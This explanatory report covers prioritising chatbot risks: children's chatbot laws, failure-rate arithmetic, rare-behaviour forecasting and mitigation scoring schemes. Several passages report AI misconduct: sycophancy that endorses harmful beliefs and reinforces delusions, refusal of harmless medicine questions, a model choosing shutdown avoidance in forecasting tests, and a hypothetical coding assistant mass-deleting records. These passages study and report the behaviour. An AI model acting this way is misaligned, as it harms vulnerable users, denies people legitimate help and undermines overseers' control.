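Lawmakers have done more about children than about any other group. Scary Mommy's *New York's New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* reports a 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which 86% of those aged 9 to 17 interacted with AI and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with a chatbot. The survey helps estimate children's share of use, but it doesn't measure how often they come to harm.

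Evidence about harm is more limited. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a companion chatbot bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites Stanford research which found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. The research also found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to repair a quarrel. The committee treats this as a danger to users in general, so these findings are not evidence that children are more susceptible than adults.

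**California.** Since January 2026, a law from the California Legislature, SB 243, has required companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users of any age, with some extra duties when the operator knows a user is a minor. In September the state replaced those extra duties with a much stricter law, SB 1119. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. If they admit children, they must also:

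- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot;
- turn off memory between conversations by default;
- refer children in crisis to help and, if a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, either notify a linked parent or offer a direct way to reach a crisis line;
- submit to independent audits.

Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027. The risk assessment resembles scoring by group because it must cover physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination.

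**New York.** The governor signed New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars operators from offering certain "unsafe" features to minors or to anyone whose age they have not determined. These include claiming a personal relationship with the user, encouraging secrecy or isolation, and engaging in "flattery or sycophancy". Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation. An older New York law requires companions to remind users of every age that they are not talking to a human. Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026), a law firm's commentary, names Georgia, Oregon and Washington among the states with similar laws.

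Both laws exempt tools that employers provide for their staff, so they probably don't cover deployment A. Both cover deployment C. New York's law probably covers deployment B, because its definition includes any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation. California's law may also cover B if B can meet a user's social needs.

The legal terms don't match the worksheet's failure modes. The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* points out that New York's law leaves "sycophancy" undefined. The June draft of California's bill defined it as validating a user's preferences or desires when the main purpose or main effect is to keep them engaged. Under that definition, a chatbot that agrees about antibiotics because it has read an outdated leaflet is not sycophantic, even though the risk to a child who takes the tablets is just as high.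 The team should keep its own failure modes as rows and record legal duties in a separate column.

### When age estimates are wrong

These laws depend on knowing who is a child. For apps in California, the phone's operating system will pass on an age bracket that it collected when someone set up the account, so a child who borrows a parent's phone will look like an adult. For websites, the state's proposed rules allow facial analysis and identity documents, among other methods, but do not accept a user's own statement of their age.

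All of these methods make mistakes. Suppose a service has a million users, 10% of them minors, and its age check is right 90% of the time for both adults and minors. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic shows what to expect:

- Minors correctly identified: 100,000 × 0.9 = 90,000
- Minors treated as adults: 100,000 × 0.1 = 10,000
- Adults treated as minors: 900,000 × 0.1 = 90,000

Half of the users given child settings would be adults, and 10,000 children would still lack that protection. The proportion of false alarms would be much higher for something rarer, such as a severe mental health crisis.

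Age checks also reduce users' privacy, for adults as much as for children. New York requires operators to delete the data immediately after the check and to offer at least one method that either doesn't need government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. These rules limit the privacy loss, but adults who want the restricted features still have to go through a check.

The simplest alternative is to make the product safer for everyone. In California, an operator that gives every user the children's protections doesn't need to know anyone's age. This approach also helps vulnerable adults, such as isolated 40-year-old men, who aren't covered by a law that forbids sycophancy only towards people under 18.

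Safer defaults also help when the operator is not allowed to use what it knows. New York's list of unsafe features includes using personal information about a user's health from an earlier session. Read literally, this means that if a 17-year-old tells a chatbot about her anorexia on Monday, it can't take this into account when she asks for diet advice on Tuesday. The law also forbids output that facilitates disordered eating, so the safest course is to give every minor diet advice suitable for someone recovering from an eating disorder.

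### Protection that makes the service worse

Safer defaults can still be paternalistic. Adults may reasonably want a companion that remembers them or a blunt answer about calories, and being lonely or ill doesn't make them incapable of deciding. Safer defaults may also give the people who most need help a worse product. The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that restrictions could hurt students from poorer families who use AI because they can't afford a tutor. The lobby has an interest in the outcome, but it is right that withdrawing a useful service harms the people who rely on it.

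If the team scores only the failures that protection prevents, more protection will always look better, so the worksheet can also include failures that protection causes. One example is "Refuses a harmless question about medicines", whose severity also differs between groups. It might score 2 for someone who can phone a doctor and 6 for someone who can't afford one.

Defaults differ greatly in how much they burden other users. The diet answer could open with the warning about eating disorders and leave out the weighing schedule unless someone asks for it, which would burden hardly anyone. A time limit on conversations would burden users much more. The June draft in California would have limited children to an hour per conversation and two hours a day unless a parent changed the setting. That might help a child who can't stop talking to a character, but it would interrupt another who is revising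 for an exam.

The operator can usually set a cautious default for adults and let them change it. That works less well in deployment C, because the man who most needs the character to disagree with him may be the first to turn the disagreement off. The operator could let him choose how warm the character sounds and how much it remembers, but not whether it endorses his belief that his sister despises him. The character can't know whether she does, and if it says so, he can still decide for himself whether to phone her.

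## Counting uses, users and time

An operator that knows how badly a failure would hurt each group of users also needs to know how often that failure will happen. Tests usually produce a rate, such as one failure in 1,000 conversations. That rate could mean one failure a year or one a minute, depending on how much people use the product.

### From a rate to a number of events

The expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the number of uses:

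Expected events = p × n

Here p is the chance of failure per use and n is the number of uses. If p is a rate per message, n has to count messages too.

Suppose deployment B, the free general chatbot, has 10 million conversations a day, and one in 10,000 is about stopping a prescribed medicine. If the chatbot wrongly agrees in 2% of those 1,000 conversations that stopping is safe, it gives dangerous advice 20 times a day, or about 7,300 times a year. A tester who asked the question ten times would have about a four-in-five chance of seeing no wrong answer.

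Sometimes the operator wants to know whether a failure will happen at all. If the uses are independent, the chance that one use goes well is 1 − p, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n, and so

P(at least one event) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a failure rate of 0.1% and 1,000 conversations, this is 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

| Conversations | Expected failures at 0.1% | Chance of at least one |
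|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The two results are easy to confuse because they are almost the same when they are small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats them as equal in a footnote about a model that gets a million queries a day and fails on one in a million. The model would average one failure a day, but about 37% of days would have none.

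For a failure that could kill many people at once, the chance of at least one event is the better measure, because a single event would be a disaster. That measure is little use for common failures. If 0.1% of conversations fail, a product with 10,000 conversations and one with 10 million are both almost certain to fail at least once, but the first will fail about ten times and the second about 10,000 times.

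Scale often has little effect on a ranking. If deployment B doubles its users and the new ones behave like the old ones, the figure in every row of the worksheet doubles and the order stays the same. The number of uses matters when a company compares products, when it decides whether the total harm is tolerable, or when some uses grow faster than others.

### Many people once or one person many times

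Imagine that deployments B and C each have 3 million conversations in a year and fail in 0.1% of them, so each has about 3,000 failures. In B, 3 million people have one conversation each, and each person's risk is 0.1%. In C, the companion app, 10,000 people have 300 conversations each. The chance that a given user meets the failure at least once is

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%

Reporting only that each product had 3,000 failures would make them look equally safe, though a user of C faces about 260 times the risk. Someone deciding whether to recommend the app to a lonely brother should care about the 26%, while a health ministry planning for the whole country might care more about the 3,000.

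The 26% also depends on every user having the same failure rate. Suppose instead that the character fails in 1% of conversations with a tenth of its users, perhaps because they hold beliefs it tends to endorse, and never fails with the rest. The average rate is still 0.1% and the total is still about 3,000, but the failures affect about 950 people instead of 2,600, and each encounters about three on average. The operator can't distinguish these cases by sampling unconnected conversations, so it has to count failures per user.

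### Harm that builds up

Even a count per user can miss the worst harm in deployment C. The man who thinks his sister despises him might raise the subject in 200 conversations, and the character might agree in 180 of them. Each agreement does little harm, so the team might rate its severity 2. But together they lead him to lose his relationship with his sister, which 180 entries rated 2 don't show. The team should add a separate row for "strengthens a false belief over months", with its own severity and an occurrence stated per user per year.

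NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, best friend and human therapist didn't know how ill she was, but she had confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist", in an exchange that ran to nearly 1,800 pages. A reviewer who read only one page might have found nothing alarming. The length of the exchange doesn't show that the chatbot caused her death, because great distress may itself lead people to talk to chatbots for longer. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* makes a similar point about at least seven suicides that The Wall Street Journal linked to long ChatGPT conversations.

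An operator worried about dependence should look at its heaviest users first, because averages are a poor guide to this kind of exposure. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that average, but also reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours in a row. If a service had a million teenage users, 2% would be 20,000 people.

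Long conversations also give a model more chances to fail. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI reported that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Even at the 99% rate, a conversation with 50 responses would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one failure if failures were independent. They probably aren't, because a model that has accepted a false premise may keep building on it. Fewer conversations would then go wrong, but those that did would contain several failures in a row.

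### What OpenAI's figures count

The best-known figures on scale come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They are shares of users measured over a week, unlike Anthropic's figures for Claude. The post doesn't give the total number of users, but Storyboard18's *Over a million ChatGPT users discuss suicide weekly, says OpenAI* (2025) put the total at over 800 million.

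| Signs in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows can't be added. The weekly figures can't be multiplied by 52 either, because one person may be in crisis for many weeks. Over a year, the number of people with signs of suicidal planning could in principle be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 62 million. OpenAI also warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can change the results a lot. It says it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases.

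These figures count people at risk, not model failures. Someone in despair who gets a kind answer and a crisis line number is still counted among the 1.2 million. As with false beliefs, the number of failures also depends on how often the model responds badly.

OpenAI has reported how much that rate changed, but not how large it was. It estimates that an update in October 2025 reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by about 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, 65% in those about other severe mental health problems, and about 80% in those about emotional reliance. If each of the 1.2 million people had one conversation and 10% of those conversations used to go badly, the update would have cut bad conversations from 120,000 to 42,000 a week. If only 1% used to go badly, the drop would have been from 12,000 to 4,200.

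Test scores don't show how often a model fails in real use. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's guidelines rose from 77% to 91%. But OpenAI picked cases that were likely to go wrong, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that the error rates on its tests do not represent average traffic. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesired answers on self-harm, though clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time when they rated such responses.

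The number of users has grown since then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives more than 900 million a week in February, and its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) gives more than a billion in September. At a billion users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people. But this estimate applies an old rate to a new number of users, as did NPR's August figure of 1.35 million, so it can't show whether suicidal users have become more or less common on ChatGPT.

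In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published tests of 77 model versions from several companies, using more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so multiplying these rates by 560,000 people would also be a mistake, but the rates are still useful for comparing models. Growth from 800 million to a billion users increases the number of people at risk by a quarter, while the highest failure rate among the newest models was about 18 times the lowest.

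### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

All these sums need a failure rate, but a test can miss a rare failure just as a sample of conversations can miss a rare use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast failures that have not yet appeared. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic. The method has four steps:

1. Measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query. A model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. A test with one answer per query would almost certainly record that query as safe, but its elicitation probability is about 0.0001.
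2. Find the extreme quantiles, meaning the elicitation probabilities that only the riskiest queries reach. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n reaches or exceeds. A deployment with 100,000 queries will contain about one query as risky as Q(100,000).
3. Extrapolate from the riskiest test queries to the riskier ones that a larger deployment will bring.
4. Turn the result into a risk for the deployment. If each query gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the elicitation probability of a different query. This is the formula from earlier without the assumption that every use is equally risky.

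The third step relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−log₁₀ Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest results in the test. An invented example shows what this means. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. When n grew tenfold, the exponent went from 4 to 3, which is three quarters of its earlier size. Under the formula, every further tenfold increase has the same effect, so the exponent is 2.25 at 10,000 queries and about 1.69 at 100,000. The riskiest query among 100,000 should therefore succeed about 10^(−1.69), or 2%, of the time, although nothing in the test came close to that.

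To check the forecasts, the researchers generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used a small part of each set to predict how risky the riskiest query in a larger part would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to make predictions about 90,000. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test results. This is an important advantage because a forecast that is too low could persuade a company to release an unsafe product.

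The researchers also tested system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model to turn it into a sales or health assistant, for example. They forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be, under the riskiest prompt, to choose a misaligned action in a multiple-choice question, such as avoiding being switched off. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. This test is closer to the situation of a developer that sells one model to many companies, though a model's multiple-choice answer may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

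The forecasts have several limits. The deployments in the experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the tests, whereas a large chatbot gets billions of queries. Each forecast depends on ten queries, so an unlucky test set can make it inaccurate. The test queries also have to resemble the real ones, but people who want to misuse a model will try another approach when one fails. To save money, most of the experiments on dangerous substances measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, even though a model could phrase the same information in many other ways.

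Angell and colleagues addressed the last problem. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers much more often, collected those answers, and corrected for the alteration. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write an answer, that answer counted one thousandth as much. The corrected estimates needed 10–20 times fewer answers to match those from ordinary sampling, and the method also worked for sycophancy. They then used their estimates to predict risks on unseen queries, as Jones and colleagues had done.

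Their results also show that small tests can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it answered each once, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times. Harmless-looking changes in wording could alter the risk by several powers of ten, so a team that tests one phrasing of a question learns little about the others.

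More recent work has estimated rarer events, but in simpler conditions. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained copies of two small models to estimate events as rare as one in a billion. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoided retraining by using more of the available compute on partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, compared several ways of producing examples of a rare behaviour on a very small model and found none that both used little compute and accurately reflected how the model fails.

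The method of Angell and colleagues needs access to the model's internal workings, which a company that rents the model may not have. The company can instead ask the developer for estimates, or sample repeatedly and use the original forecasting method. These experiments mostly studied single answers, so estimating the risk in Deployment C over months of conversation would also require a realistic model of how a lonely user replies.

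### One model behind many products

The formula for the chance of at least one event applies only when failures are independent, but failures are often correlated when many products use the same model. One error in the model can appear in all of those products at once, and an update can introduce it everywhere on the same day.

Imagine 1,000 pharmacies, each with a chatbot that has a 1% chance this year of starting to give a wrong dose for some drug. If the chatbots are unrelated, about ten will develop the fault, and almost certainly at least one will. If they all run on one model and the fault is in the model, there is a 99% chance that none will develop it and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The expected number is ten in both cases:

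1,000 × 0.01 = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

An expected count therefore doesn't show the difference. Ten faulty chatbots are a local problem that other pharmacies can help with, but a thousand could overwhelm poison centres, and a customer who checked the dose at another pharmacy would get the same wrong answer. One advantage of a shared model is that the developer may be able to correct all 1,000 chatbots with one repair, but only if somebody notices the fault and reports it.

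Real products fall between these extremes. Their instructions, filters and sources of information differ, and the experiments with system prompts and reworded questions suggest that such differences can greatly change failure rates. An outdated leaflet in one pharmacy's files would affect only that pharmacy, whereas a tendency to agree with confident users would probably affect many.

Each pharmacy faces only its own 1% chance of failure and may reasonably put other failures first. The developer could face 1,000 failures at once, so it should give the fault a higher priority than any single customer would. The developer's worksheet should record whether the cause lies in the shared model or in one product. The same problem could arise within Deployment A if the second programmer checks the code with an assistant built on the same model, because both assistants may miss the same security hole.

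### User numbers in law

Some laws use a service's number of users as a rough measure of how much damage it could do. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, imposes its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. In August 2026 the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to get the designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

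By January 2027 OpenAI must start to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses, including those to children, health, elections and fundamental rights. It must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its global annual revenue. The Commission can withdraw the designation if a service stays below 45 million users for a year.

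OpenAI reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users, but that figure covers only ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat, often without web search. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the question is unsettled. This matters because the conversations most like those in deployment C may involve no search. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* predicts that other AI assistants that search the web will face designation if they have enough users.

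The AI Act applies user numbers to models instead of services. Annex XIII lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. One is the number of registered end users, which has no fixed threshold. Another is the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The models behind the largest chatbots probably qualify regardless of user numbers, because the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

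Thresholds like these are easy to check, but they don't measure how long each person uses a service or how vulnerable that person is. Deployment C has 10,000 users, far below 45 million, so the DSA's strictest duties would not apply to it even if every user talked to the character all night.

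## Taking mitigations into account

A severe failure may do little harm if something reliably stops it, as the tests and the second programmer often do in deployment A, the coding assistant. To rank failures, a team has to decide how much credit each safeguard deserves, and a safeguard that exists only in a policy document deserves none.

### Where a mitigation acts

A mitigation can prevent a failure, catch it, interrupt the harm or repair the damage. The table gives an example of each, with the score it can lower once it is in place.

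| What it does | Example | Score it can lower | Evidence that earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents the failure | Retraining a chatbot to correct false beliefs | Occurrence | Failure rates before and after, in realistic conversations |
| Catches the failure | A second programmer who reads the code | Detection | The share of deliberately planted errors that the reader finds |
| Interrupts the harm | An emergency stop, or a cap on what one command can change | Detection for the stop, severity for the cap | The time a stop takes in a drill, or failed attempts to exceed the cap |
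| Repairs the damage | A backup of the customer database | Severity | A complete restoration from the backup |

Evidence of prevention depends on how many tests the team runs. Suppose deployment B, the free general chatbot, used to agree in 2% of relevant conversations that it was safe to stop a prescribed medicine. After retraining, the operator runs 300 test conversations and sees no failures. If the true rate were still 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

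0.99^300 ≈ 5%

The operator can therefore be fairly confident that the rate has at least halved. It would need about 3,000 clean conversations to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%. *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also recommends testing under conditions similar to real use and regularly reassessing whether existing controls work.

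Catching a failure helps only if someone can act on it in time. If a filter flags a dangerous answer but nobody reads the flag for days, the filter should not improve the detection score.

The value of an emergency stop also depends on how quickly someone uses it. Suppose the coding assistant has permission to run commands and starts deleting customer records at 1,000 a minute. If an engineer takes 20 minutes to notice and stop it, 20,000 records are gone. A drill would have revealed this delay, and NIST includes response times among its safety measures. A rule that no command may delete more than 50 records without approval works even when nobody is watching, so it reduces severity directly.

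Repair is the easiest kind of mitigation to overrate. A backup that nobody has restored may turn out to be empty. When people are harmed, the team should find out how many of them got help. Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a good complaints process must, among other things, be one that people know about, trust and can use. The man in deployment C who stopped answering his sister's messages probably wouldn't complain, because he thinks the character was right. Even if he did, the company could refund his subscription but couldn't restore his relationship with her. A refund policy should therefore earn no credit in that row.

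### Inherent and residual risk

The worksheet should record both the inherent risk, before mitigations are counted, and the residual risk left after them. Here are two invented rows from deployment A, scored by severity, occurrence and detection in that order:

| Failure | Inherent RPN | Residual RPN |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees that an insecure library encrypts passwords | 8 × 4 × 8 = 256 | 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 |
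| Writes code in an inconsistent style | 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 | 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 |

The password failure has a lower residual score because a security scanner checks the code before release. A team that saw only the residual scores would think the two failures equally important. It might switch the scanner off to save time, which would put the password failure back at 256. If the team saw only the inherent scores, it might spend months on a problem the scanner already handles. With both scores, it can see that the password failure needs little new work as long as somebody keeps the scanner running.

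Customers need the residual figure as well. NIST asks organisations to document residual risks for the companies that acquire their systems and the people who use them. It defines these as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which could be read as excluding a risk that a safeguard has halved, but developers should report the remaining half too.

It can be hard to say what an AI system would be like without mitigations. A chatbot's training to refuse dangerous requests is a safeguard, but nobody can remove it and leave the rest of the model unchanged. It is simplest to treat training as part of the model. Inherent risk is then the risk of this model without its filters, reviewers, caps and backups. If the developer retrains the model, the team should score both inherent and residual risk again.

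### Why a fix can raise or lower priority

Once a safeguard works, the failure it addresses usually needs less attention. But an easy fix that nobody has applied yet raises a failure's priority, as with the broken link to a crisis line discussed earlier.

Suppose that in deployment B, agreement with false medical beliefs contributes to 100 serious injuries a year. Retraining would take 50 weeks of work and prevent 20 of them. Separately, bad advice about insulin contributes to 10 injuries a year, and a warning that takes one week to add would prevent 5. The yearly injuries prevented per week of work are:

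- Retraining: 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4
- Insulin warning: 5 ÷ 1 = 5

The operator should add the warning first, even though false medical beliefs cause ten times as many injuries. Once the warning is working, the insulin problem falls to 5 injuries a year, and if there is no other easy way to reduce it, retraining comes next. The warning therefore raises the insulin problem's priority until it is added and lowers it afterwards, so the team should never count a planned fix in the residual score. If the worksheet counts next month's warning as already in place, the problem will look less urgent and the warning may never get added.

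This method can also go wrong if there is always another small fix to make. Retraining might then never begin, and 100 people would be injured every year while the team improved its warnings. Slow work on a large risk should have its own staff and start alongside the quick fixes.

### When there is no fix

Some failures have no known fix, or none that works well enough. How much a given amount of effort would reduce a risk is called its tractability. It should have its own column in the worksheet. If a team scored tractability from 0 to 10 and multiplied it by the other scores, a fatal failure with no remedy would get

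10 × 10 × 10 × 0 = 0

The sheet would then show no risk at all for the failure that the team could do least about.

Suppose the company behind deployment C can't stop its character from strengthening users' false beliefs over months of conversation. Retraining makes the character disagree at first, but after a few weeks it starts agreeing with users again. The company still has at least three options. It can restrict the app, for example by preventing the character from judging what a user's relatives think of him. It can delay the release until long simulated conversations go well. It can also fund research into a remedy, but research does nothing for people already using the app, so it shouldn't replace the other two.

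NIST lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as possible responses to a high-priority risk. Transferring a risk might mean buying insurance, which would cover the company if it were sued but wouldn't protect the man or his sister. NIST also asks organisations to consider alternatives that don't use AI, which for isolated people might include a telephone service staffed by volunteers. If such a service would work nearly as well, accepting the app's risk is harder to justify.

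### How official schemes count mitigation

The NIST framework's Manage function, which covers responses to risk, recommends prioritising treatment by "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods", but it gives no formula or weights and doesn't specify which way resources should count. One team could read it as advice to start with cheap fixes, and another as permission to ignore a danger it can't afford to address. A separate provision guards against the second reading by stating that an organisation should show, before deployment, that the residual risk is within its tolerance. A shortage of money can therefore change the order in which a team addresses risks, but it doesn't justify releasing a product whose residual risk exceeds that tolerance, although the organisation sets the tolerance itself.

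Canada uses a formula. Federal departments that automate administrative decisions have to complete a questionnaire. In the May 2026 version of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points and 41 questions about mitigation are worth up to 77. A department that gets at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its raw risk score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level:

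- Level I: 0–25%
- Level II: 26–50%
- Level III: 51–75%
- Level IV: 76–100%

Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more demanding peer review and more human involvement in decisions.

Take an invented system with 95 risk points and 62 mitigation points:

1. Mitigation: 62 ÷ 77 = 80.5%, so the department gets the deduction.
2. Current score: 95 × 0.85 = 80.75.
3. Percentage: 80.75 ÷ 169 = 47.8%, which is Level II.

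With one fewer mitigation point, the department would score 79.2% and get no deduction. The system would stay at 95 ÷ 169 = 56.2%, or Level III.

In PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, the federal procurement department assessed a prototype assistant that helps its staff clear a backlog of pay problems. The system got 54 points for risk, including 3 because its clients are particularly vulnerable and 4 because it uses personal information. It got 37 for mitigation under an older version of the questionnaire, which had fewer mitigation points available. That was enough for the 15% deduction, which lowered the score to 54 × 0.85 = 45.9, rounded to 46, and put the system at Level II. By contrast, a claims-processing system in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* had 30 points for risk and 29 for mitigation, and its score stayed at 30.

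The small deduction is a strength of the scheme. A system with the maximum risk score would still be at 85% after the deduction, so no amount of mitigation could get it out of Level IV. But the deduction is the same whichever risk the mitigation addresses, so points for protecting privacy can help reduce a score that is high because the decisions are hard to reverse. A department also earns many of the points for having a process, such as an audit trail or a consultation, even if it doesn't know whether the process prevents any harm.

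Two other features are more worrying. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is suitably cautious for a mitigation question, but for a risk question, not knowing the answer makes the system look safer. The deduction can also move a system to a level that requires fewer safeguards. At Level II, for example, the rules let PSPC automate decisions without direct human involvement, although it chose to leave them to its staff.

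Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles, by contrast, companies should address all the harm they do to human rights. If they can't do everything at once, they should start with the most severe harms and those they could no longer remedy if they waited. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. The rule for setting the order doesn't mention likelihood or cost.

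Suppose deployment C has overcharged all 10,000 of its users by $5, and its character is also encouraging some of them to cut off their families. The company can refund the money next month with little harm done, but by then some of the family relationships may be beyond repair. Under the Guiding Principles, the company should fix the character first, even if the refunds would be much easier. In practice it may be able to do both at once, since accounts staff can issue refunds while engineers work on the character.

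The United Nations also addresses companies that have little control over a harm. Suppose a developer supplies the model behind deployment C and the app's owner refuses to make changes. The developer should try to gain more influence, perhaps by offering technical help. If it can't, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm that would cause. The developer's lack of control doesn't make the harm to users any less severe.

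Severity-first ranking works well for harms that are already happening but less well for possible harms, because without some estimate of likelihood it has the same problem as the military's worst-case rule.

### What 272 experts expected from mitigation

Most of these schemes apply to one organisation or system. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* how far mitigation would reduce AI risks worldwide. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

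The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 kinds of risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

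They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments added no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for four of the risks. The last column is calculated from the rounded figures.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
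|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, only five did: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%. The experts thought some of the remaining risks were hard to reduce even with safer models. One pointed out that the companies developing AI are often in the best position to profit from it, which gives them even more power.

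MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, ranks the risks by how much mitigation reduces their average severity. The size of this reduction isn't a reliable measure of how tractable a risk is. Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a higher starting score has more room to fall, and they didn't ask the experts which mitigations would work or how hard each risk would be to reduce. They suggest that a catastrophic risk with no effective mitigation might call for restrictions on deployment or a moratorium on development.

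The average severity scores give another reason for caution. On a scale from 1 to 5, mitigation reduced them by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for every risk, from privacy violations to weapons. Some of these risks may be much easier to reduce than others, since they have very little in common, so perhaps many experts just assumed that mitigation helps and took a similar amount off each score. The description of the mitigation scenario was also only one sentence long, so one expert may have imagined a strict international treaty while another imagined better software testing.

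The probabilities may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried about it than most experts are, and specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although they used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths. The study's estimates were also very uncertain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for concentration of power under business as usual ran from 12.1% to 24.8%.

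The study is still useful as a record of what informed people worry about and where they doubt that ordinary precautions will be enough, but it can't supply scores for a particular product. For example, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked only 20th of the 24 risks for severity, but this may be the most important risk for deployment C.

### Estimating the effect of one safeguard

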